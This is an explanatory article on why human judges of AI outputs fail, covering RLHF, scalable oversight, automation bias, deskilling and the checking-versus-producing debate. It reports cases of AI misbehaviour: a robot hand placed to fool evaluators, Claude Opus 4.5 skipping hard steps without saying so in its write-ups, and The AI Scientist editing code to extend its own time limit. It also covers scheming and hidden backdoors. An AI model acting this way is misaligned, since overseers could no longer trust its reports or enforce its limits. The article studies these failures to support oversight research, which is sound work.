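# Weak human judges of capable AI systems: causes, effects on training and testing, and the evidence

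## What does it mean for a human judge of AI to be weak?

AI developers rely on people to judge whether a model's outputs are good. Developers use these judgments to train models, to measure how capable they are, and to assess whether they are safe enough to release. A human judge is weak when he or she systematically fails to tell good outputs from bad ones that look good. This matters because a wrong answer that convinces the judge gets the same reward in training, and the same score in testing, as a right one.

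In a simple early case, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from human choices instead of a hand-written score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the one they preferred, usually within five seconds. About 900 such choices, less than an hour of someone's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. But OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), shows a robot that was supposed to grasp an object and instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that in the video it only seemed to have a grip.

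The judges saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, where a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. Nothing suggests that they were inattentive or disagreed about what a grasp is, and a hundred more judges watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake. The developers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which helped people estimate depth. They could do that because they had another way to find out that the hand was empty.

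### Where human verdicts enter

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement at every stage of training a model to behave as people want, from data curation to audits and the oversight of systems in use. People write demonstrations for the model to imitate, choose between two outputs, supply the answer keys for automatic tests, and grade work that no automatic test covers. Safety reviews also depend on human judgement, though less obviously. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely test an advanced system by putting it where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as the system's honesty on test questions, and somebody has to decide how much those substitutes reveal.

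The path from verdict to behaviour is easiest to follow in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and went through three steps:

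1. The contractors wrote examples of good responses. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its prediction of how much people would like the response.
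3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting far from the model of step 1.

Step 3 is designed to need no human labels. Christiano and colleagues found it far too expensive to ask a human about everything an agent does, so their judges saw less than 1% of it and a reward model scored the rest.

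RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a language model after its initial training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) places it beside training on example instructions and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks where success can be checked, such as mathematics. With verifiable rewards, people exercise their judgement when they write the answer key or the test suite. RLHF is left largely with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so people's direct verdicts now count most where an automatic check is hardest to build.

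### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, both teams relied on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a hidden score r, and it assumes that the chance of a judge choosing output A over output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

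When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An output that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with games in place of choices. Training a reward model adjusts its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log P(chosen over rejected), and training lowers the average loss. One ranking of nine outputs supplies 36 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing outputs than when giving absolute scores.

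This procedure does not check whether answers are correct. Suppose a question has a right answer and a wrong but persuasive one, and 60% of judges prefer the wrong one. The best fit scores the wrong answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and collecting more choices only makes that estimate more precise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. In this example, that makes the result slightly worse. The adjustment assumes that random answers have weakened the measured preference, so it strengthens the preference to compensate, and the wrong answer's lead grows to about 0.45.

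Judges can favour the worse option without being persuaded to. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Actions of type A are worth 1, and judges always recognise this. Actions of type B can be worth 10, but judges recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise value them at 0. Judges will therefore prefer type A in most comparisons, although type B is worth more on average.

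### True quality, approval and predicted approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three quantities. True quality (R*) is how good an output is by the standard we care about. Approval (R-human) is the judge's verdict. Predicted approval (R-train) is the reward that training uses, normally the output of a reward model.

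Their programming experiment shows how much true quality, human approval and reward can differ. A program had true quality if it passed every test in a benchmark's suite, which averaged 34 tests. Approval came from students who had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they built a substitute based on how they had seen judges work. Because the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the suite.

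| Pair of quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One person's verdict and another's | 0.63 |
| Predicted approval and a person's verdict | 0.59 |
| True quality and a person's verdict | 0.49 |

So the substitute predicted a person's verdict almost as well as a second person did, and better than the truth did. It was only a stand-in for a reward model, tested on one kind of task, but the result illustrates how a reward model can predict human approval very well and still reproduce the mistakes that its judges share. Improving the reward model makes its predictions of approval more accurate without bringing approval any closer to true quality.

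The reference answers that researchers use to measure true quality often come from people too. In the reading test that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people without a time limit had settled the correct answers, while the judges in the experiment had three minutes. A reference answer has to come from better means than the judge has, such as more time, more expertise or a full set of tests. When nobody has better means, researchers can measure only approval, so they can't tell a weak judge from a strong one.

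A judge can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Suppose two judges assess the same 100 outputs, 60 right and 40 wrong, and each makes 30 mistakes, so both are 70% accurate. The strict judge rejects 25 right outputs and accepts 5 of the 40 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 12.5%. The lenient judge rejects 5 right outputs and accepts 25 wrong ones, a rate of 62.5%. If the lenient judge's verdicts serve as a reward, training can steer a model towards the wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

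### Random and systematic error

The obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several. Whether it works depends on the kind of error.

If eleven judges decide independently whether an answer is correct, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. The judges' error is random in the sense that they make different mistakes, which mostly cancel out when their votes are combined.

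Now suppose the answer contains a persuasive mistake, so that each judge, still independent of the others, is right only 40% of the time. A majority of eleven judges is then right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single judge, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. This error is systematic, meaning that most judges err in the same direction, so adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely.

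Average accuracy does not show which situation one is in. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average is 70%, as in the harmless case, but a majority of eleven is right only about 80% of the time instead of 92%. Adding judges cannot raise that figure much above 80%, and as the panel grows it falls toward 75%, because the majority becomes reliably right on the easy questions and reliably wrong on the others.

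Agreement between judges is no better a guide to their accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which they describe as quite high. If every comparison had one right answer, and judges erred independently and equally often, that rate would fit judges who are right either 84% or 16% of the time.

Real judges do not err independently. Casper and colleagues note that annotators can err in the same direction. For example, instructions to select text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to favour evasive answers. In the extreme case where eleven judges all share a mistake, their votes carry no more information than a single vote.

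### Carelessness, disagreement and deception

Some bad verdicts have other causes. Many annotators earn a fixed sum per item, which rewards cutting corners, and people get tired or bored. Casper and colleagues class these errors as tractable because better pay, more time and second opinions reduce them. They classify the robot hand as a case of partial observability, which they also consider tractable because people judge better when shown the missing information. They call the problem fundamental when people judge a difficult output badly despite having perfect information and plenty of time, or when the output misleads them. The line between carelessness and weakness is not sharp, though, because carelessness also produces systematic errors if every hurried judge skips the same tedious check.

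Disagreement about values is different from weakness, because two people may understand an answer perfectly and want different things from it. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three projects and object that current methods treat the differences as noise, so the majority's preferences win. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT mostly reflects the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers themselves. A rough way to separate the two problems is to ask whether the judge would change the verdict after learning what he or she had missed. If so, the judge was weak, but a judge who knows everything relevant and keeps the same verdict may not have made an error.

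A judge can be weak whether or not the model is deceptive. Bowkis and colleagues call a system scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and their central argument is that systematic, undetected errors can arise without any scheming. In the robot hand example, OpenAI writes of policies that "trick the evaluators", but the robot didn't need a plan to do this. Training reinforced whatever movements the judges picked, and they picked ones that put the hand in front of an object. A scheming system would also benefit from a weak judge.

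### The problem of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave this problem its usual name, scalable oversight. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose designers want it to earn a good verdict from a user who has inspected the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug would score well on visible dirt but badly on the long inspection.

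They propose using careful verdicts sparingly. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, as they call it, the robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions, but its performance on all of them counts. It therefore has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the careful verdict, and when. This assumes that the careful verdict is sound, meaning that somebody who looked for long enough would find the mess.

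Later definitions weaken that assumption. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills, in which case giving the judge a few more hours might not help. The definition from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) falls somewhere between the two, covering behaviour that people cannot judge efficiently. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, includes both difficulties, describing them as the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate. They call for different remedies, and progress on either has been slow to reach practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

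Calling someone a weak judge therefore tells us little unless we also specify, among other things, the task. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they easily recognise pictures of buses, though hardly anyone can define what makes a picture a picture of a bus. Problems arise with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed. Deciding what a body of research implies is often such a task.

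The budget matters just as much. A reader who would answer a question correctly in an hour may get it wrong in three minutes. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a forum post, adds that oversight can also fail because a fixed budget yields too few labels or because the labels arrive too late. An AI agent that has to wait for a review of a risky action gets less done, and training that uses labels as they come in works worse when they are delayed. An excellent judge who needs a day per verdict may therefore be of little use for training.

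Whether a judge is weak can also depend on which system they are judging, even when the task and the time allowed stay the same. Someone who reliably finds the bugs in a clumsy program can miss the only bug in a program that is otherwise better than any they could write.

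## Why does judging get harder as AI systems improve?

A judge is worth having only if their review improves the answers. This becomes harder as the model improves and makes fewer mistakes, even if the judge's skill stays the same.

Suppose a model answers questions that have two options, and picks the right one with probability p. A judge reviews every answer, rejecting wrong answers at rate d and right answers at rate f, and the other option replaces whatever the judge rejects. Each wrong answer rejected is a gain and each right answer rejected is a loss, so accuracy changes by (1 − p)d − pf. For a judge who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the results per 100 answers are:

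| Right before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| 90 | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 89.7 |

The judge raises the first model's accuracy by 11 points and lowers the second's by 3. The break-even point is p = d/(d + f), here 6/7, or about 86%. Above that accuracy, a model makes so few errors that the judge catches fewer wrong answers than it rejects right ones. A judge who catches 60% of errors would have to reject fewer than one in 165 right answers to improve on the model that is right 99% of the time.

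*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of medical diagnosis in which something similar may have happened. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the physicians had to work out diagnoses rather than just approve or reject a finished answer, and nobody measured why those with GPT-4 scored lower than the model did alone. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

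The example unrealistically keeps d and f fixed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) adds that they also detect less the longer they keep watch. If the judge catches only 40% of the errors made by the model that is right 90% of the time, the loss from review grows from 3 points to 5. But a judge who has come to trust the model will probably reject fewer right answers too. With d at 30% and f at 2%, review adds about 1 point, although 70% of the errors get through. Whether review helps or hurts depends partly on what people believe about the system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's capability affect their effort, and therefore whether a better AI improves the team's performance.

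In practice, a rejected answer often gets a second review instead of being replaced automatically. When the model is right 90% of the time, the judge in the example rejects 15 answers in 100, and 9 of those were right. If a second reviewer settles those 15 cases and gets 60% of them right, overall accuracy stays at 90%. If the reviewer gets 80% right, accuracy rises by 3 points, whereas replacing every rejected answer lowered it by 3. But with the 99% model, about 94% of the rejected answers were right, so the second reviewer improves accuracy only by being right more than 94% of the time on the cases that the first judge found doubtful.

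### Less knowledge, less time and less to see

Besides the rarity of errors, the most obvious reason judges catch a smaller share of them as systems improve is that the model may know more than the judge. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives these figures for GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology: experts with PhDs answer roughly 65% correctly, the best GPT-4 result was 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores roughly 94%. The comparison is imperfect, but if the expert's errors and the 2026 model's were independent, the model would be right on about 89% of the questions that only one of them answered correctly. An expert's disagreement used to be good evidence that the model was wrong, but it is now weak evidence.

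A better-qualified judge helps, as long as one exists. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, mention experienced software developers who rely too much on AI when they work in an unfamiliar programming language. An expert in that language could judge the AI's work instead. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a later stage, when the case for an AI system's safety might rest on concepts that no human has, so no human would be qualified to judge it.

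People who know enough to judge an AI system's work may still lack the time to do it. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, produces plans, commands, intermediate results and written reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they act, and Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention to what they are approving, a pattern known as approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider problem oversight saturation and notes that it can begin long before anything visibly goes wrong. People also deliberately check less at times. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users said they did so when they were in a hurry or when little seemed to be at stake.

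Extra reviewers would relieve this shortage, but they would be expensive because human review is still the normal method. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. So accuracy alone does not determine how much human review a system will need. Having another AI do the review does not remove the need for human attention if someone then has to check that AI.

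The judge often sees only a report of the work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its write-up. It typically left out the harder parts, where an omission was not immediately obvious. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not. His experience comes from unusually hard, long-running tasks. He thought it about 70% likely that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar problems to persist on work that is very difficult to check.

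A result can look fine even when the method behind it was flawed. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who judged only the final paper would not have known this. Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where agents appeared to complete tasks, but closer review showed that they had taken shortcuts or used misaligned data.

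Records of an AI system's actions can help a judge who cannot see those actions, whereas better pay cannot. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, concludes that existing methods of oversight largely work for today's systems. Developers can monitor what a model does and read the reasoning it writes down. The institute identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, for example if future models reason internally instead of in text. Reading records also takes time, so the shortage of time becomes a problem again.

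Finally, the evidence that would correct a judge may come late. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. To learn what the radiologists had missed, researchers had to wait for the cancers that surfaced between screenings. These were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), but a judge who had to decide earlier would not have known that. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

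Sometimes the evidence of a system's errors exists, but nobody puts it together. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see its overall record. Delays in discovering errors are likely to become more common as systems become more capable, because people will give them work whose consequences take longer to appear, such as choosing a research programme.

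### Unfamiliar errors and familiar ones

People who review other people's work know roughly where to look for mistakes because they have made the same ones themselves. AI systems can make different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the other model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it. The mistake is easy to fix once someone points it out, so training reviewers on past AI errors should help them with known kinds of mistake, but it cannot prepare them for new kinds that a new model makes.

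Some evidence, however, suggests that strange mistakes may put people on their guard when they notice them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors were not human-like. The file name is a worry because it is a strange mistake in a place where few people would look.

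Judges may also be less likely to correct a mistake when the AI makes a similar one. People tend to seek out and accept information that fits what they already believe and disregard the rest, which is called confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of physicians assessing the risk of recurring ear infections, in which almost none revised a wrong judgement after the AI had agreed with it. These cases made up two thirds of all the errors.

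Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for information oneself, and it can affect judges who did not already hold the mistaken view. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission). Sánchez describes an experiment on each. In the first, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the results show that radiologists are susceptible to the bias but not how often it misleads them in practice. In the second, ten breast-screening readers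 looked at examinations with and without an AI's prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

The effect was much smaller among pathologists. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) report that 28 experts dropped an initially correct estimate for wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%, while their performance improved overall. Time pressure made the resulting errors worse but not more frequent. In the other analysis, time pressure also weakened confirmation bias on the same kind of task. The reason is unclear, but people in a hurry may rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

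Neither bias is new or unique to AI. In one experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. But as AI systems improve, deferring to them leads to the right answer more often. Following a system that is nearly always right is sensible, and Passi and Singh argue that this can make very reliable agents harder to oversee than unreliable ones. People also defer more when an output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Advanced systems are likely to produce more such outputs.

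### Loss of skill

Relying on AI can also make people worse at judging it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its human operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work no longer do the work that taught them to recognise a bad result.

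The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced an AI to flag adenomas, a type of precancerous growth. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which the physician found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 physicians had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The study was not a randomised trial, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the drop. Sánchez, whose search found no other direct evidence of the effect in physicians, treats the result as an early signal, not as proof of a lasting loss of skill.

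Other people may never acquire the skill. Researchers at Anthropic had 52 software engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is a large part of judging AI-written code. The same article describes accountants who had used an automated system, not an AI, for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

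Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that users can evaluate the documents a search engine returns but have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to get used to them. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and some of the evidence it cites comes from users' own accounts. Still, the remedies they list are easy to try. Overseers can take enforced breaks and regularly do the underlying task without AI, and employers can plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them.

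### What pay and training can change

Accepting AI advice can be rational even for a judge who would do better alone. In the model that Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) set out in *When Thinking Pays Off*, working out an answer costs effort λ, a right answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β. The judge gains by accepting the AI's answer whenever

P(AI right) ≥ P(judge right) − λ/(γ + β)

If a judge working out the answer alone would be right 80% of the time, and avoiding that effort is worth a tenth of what is at stake, the judge does best to accept any advice that is at least 70% reliable. This choice involves no bias, and explaining the AI's limits to the judge would not change the calculation.

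Paying people for correct results becomes a less effective way to keep them careful as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports. When the AI errs once in 100 answers, careful checking changes the outcome at most once in 100 answers, so the reward for catching that error has to cover the effort of checking the other 99 too. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, it must grow at least as fast as 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% multiplies that minimum by ten. Other pay formulas based only on accuracy can slow this growth but cannot stop it.

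One proposed solution is for the employer to make errors common again by deliberately corrupting a small fraction of the AI's answers and paying a bonus to judges who correct them. The reward for paying attention then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on how often the AI fails by itself. But the effect of a bonus depends on its design. Holstein and colleagues tested two kinds on 180 people who classified distorted images with an AI's advice. When participants could earn a bonus for every correct answer they worked out themselves, they chased the bonus at the expense of accuracy. Offering the bonus only where the AI was unsure reduced overreliance and improved results.

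The proof by Yin and colleagues covers only the judge's effort. They assume that a judge who tries hard enough catches every error and that the judge never rejects correct work. In the terms of the earlier example, f is zero, so the judge can become useless but never harmful. The employer can also plant only errors it already knows how to recognise, so planting errors can keep a judge alert but cannot help anyone recognise a mistake that nobody has yet identified.

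Warnings and general training about AI have not reliably prevented automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found the bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. In a more recent trial, wrong AI suggestions misled physicians even after 20 hours of training in AI literacy, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training helped. Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people better. The most experienced radiologists lost much less accuracy than the novices. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with only 20 residents in breast imaging, residents at a higher level of training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias.

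Money can buy judges' time and attention, and regular practice can probably preserve their skill. Experts are less likely to follow bad advice, but they still sometimes do. Neither pay nor training gives judges knowledge that no person has, shows them actions that nobody recorded, or provides results that have not come in yet.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much these limits matter depends on how crisp or fuzzy the task is. Bowkis and colleagues take those terms from a 2024 post on AI researcher Jan Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and treat them as the two ends of a spectrum. Writing the code for a specified experiment is a crisp task, while writing a good essay is a fuzzy one. Readers still recognise a good essay well enough for their verdicts to be useful in training.

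Choosing between research proposals is probably a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, on which people's verdicts are much less dependable. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written proposals and estimated that they would agree on the better of two 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and the authors kept only preferences held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores brought it to 77%. Some disagreements had mundane causes, such as a misread passage, but others were about whether a technique would work. The filtering makes the test more dependable by leaving out many of the cases that experts are least able to judge.

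Even if the researchers had all agreed, they could still have been wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the aether as an example of judgement that was consistently wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that this medium existed and carried light waves, and a panel of leading physicists of the time would have marked down a paper that denied it.

Tasks with easily checked results also involve decisions that are hard to check. An AI that tests another model for bad behaviour may produce code that runs and numbers that add up, but it also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the situation and how to interpret what the model did. As agents take on longer projects, they make more of these decisions, and the reviewer sees fewer of them. In physics, later experiments exposed the mistake about the aether, beginning with Michelson and Morley's in 1887. A reviewer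 who has to approve an AI system before anyone can safely observe it in a dangerous situation cannot count on a similar correction.

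## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

People often judge work they could not do themselves. Someone who could not build a phone can pick a good one, and football fans recognise a good pass they could not have played. If checking is generally easier than producing, human judges could stay useful long after AI systems overtake them at the work itself.

Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, defended OpenAI's plan for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, partly on these grounds. The argument goes roughly like this:

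1. In many domains, evaluating a piece of work takes less effort or skill than producing it.
2. A person with an AI assistant can therefore judge the output of an AI about as capable as the assistant, even on tasks that the person could not do alone. Those verdicts can serve as a training signal.
3. The same is true of alignment research.
4. So people do not have to solve alignment unaided. AI systems can produce most of the research, and people can concentrate on evaluating it.

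Leike does not expect step 2 to work forever. It only has to work until people can supervise a large amount of AI-produced alignment research.

He supports step 1 with examples from logic puzzles, sport, consumer goods and employment. Hiring would be pointless if firms had to redo employees' work to check it, so they must get some useful signal from evaluations that take much less work. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while checking that it works is quick. That seems right for the features a visitor can see, but the same quick check would not reveal that the site stores its passwords unprotected.

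For step 3, Leike uses the example of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of them. Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

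His other, stronger argument for step 3 is that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, so purely human research would be in just as much trouble. But an AI's proposal, unlike a human colleague's, comes from training that rewarded whatever reviewers approved. Leike warns that work constructed to fool the judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, an attacker can plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the randomness during its training, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible would miss it in the training code. He also leaves open how much easier checking is than producing when judges cannot try the work out. If a program may be malicious, running it is dangerous, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

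### The analogy with NP

Computer scientists have an exact version of step 1. A problem with a yes-or-no answer belongs to the class NP if every "yes" comes with a certificate, meaning evidence that is short and quick to check. More precisely, there has to be a checking procedure V such that, for every question x,

the answer to x is yes ⇔ V(x, w) accepts for some certificate w,

where the length of w and the running time of V grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x.

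Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches and a list of 400 conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on". The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every condition, if one exists. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰, far too many to try. But anyone given a setting that works can confirm it by going through the list once. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, have no solving method that is fast in general. This is the conjecture P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly.

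The definition requires a certificate only when the answer is yes. If no setting of the switches works, there may be no short proof of that. This matters for AI oversight because the claim "this program has a security hole" has a certificate, an input that exploits the hole, while "this program has no security holes" is a claim about every possible input. A system that reports holes one at a time can help people fix a program without giving them good evidence that none are left.

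The analogy also requires that someone has written V down and that whoever carries it out makes no mistakes. A weak judge is in effect a V that accepts some false certificates. P ≠ NP is irrelevant to both requirements because it concerns only how hard the search is once a sound V exists.

Some tasks seem harder to check than to do. In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike mentions that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and that encrypting something is easier than breaking the encryption. He argues that academic research is not like this. The encryption example is also much less troubling if the judge can demand evidence. Nobody can tell by looking that an encrypted file is a picture of a dog, but the person who encrypted it can make the check quick by handing over the key.

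A judge who sets the rules can reject any answer that comes without supporting evidence. Leike would reject a program that depends on an AI's hunch that a certain number is prime if the AI cannot support the hunch, even if the hunch is right. This policy keeps out hidden errors but also rejects some good work, so people may have to do some tasks themselves that a model could have done well.

### The buyer who misses the flaw

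John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues against the hopeful view that checking is easier. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects that close study of his keyboard, chair, refrigerator or almost anything else around him would reveal flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He did not notice these flaws when buying, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. For instance, a badly placed screen makes his neck sore only after a long time, and even then he has to work out why. He expects people who hand alignment research to AI to miss flaws in the same way, because they will not know what to look for.

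Wentworth presents this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on learning from human choices. Wentworth gives almost no probability to the view that checking is generally easy. In the comments on the post, several people denied that Christiano holds that view. One objected that Wentworth had answered a different claim, since checking can be easier than producing without being easy. On this reading, a refrigerator's hidden flaws are counterevidence only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Others pointed out that a buyer can tell many things right away, such as whether a chair is comfortable or a bottle is watertight.

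In the same discussion, Wentworth argued that choosing the best refrigerator lies outside NP, because he could not write a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him by his long-term values. A commenter replied that this has little to do with complexity, since nobody has stated the choice as a computational problem and unlimited computing power would therefore not help. The correction seems right, but Wentworth's worry remains, because the judge still has no test to apply to the AI's answer.

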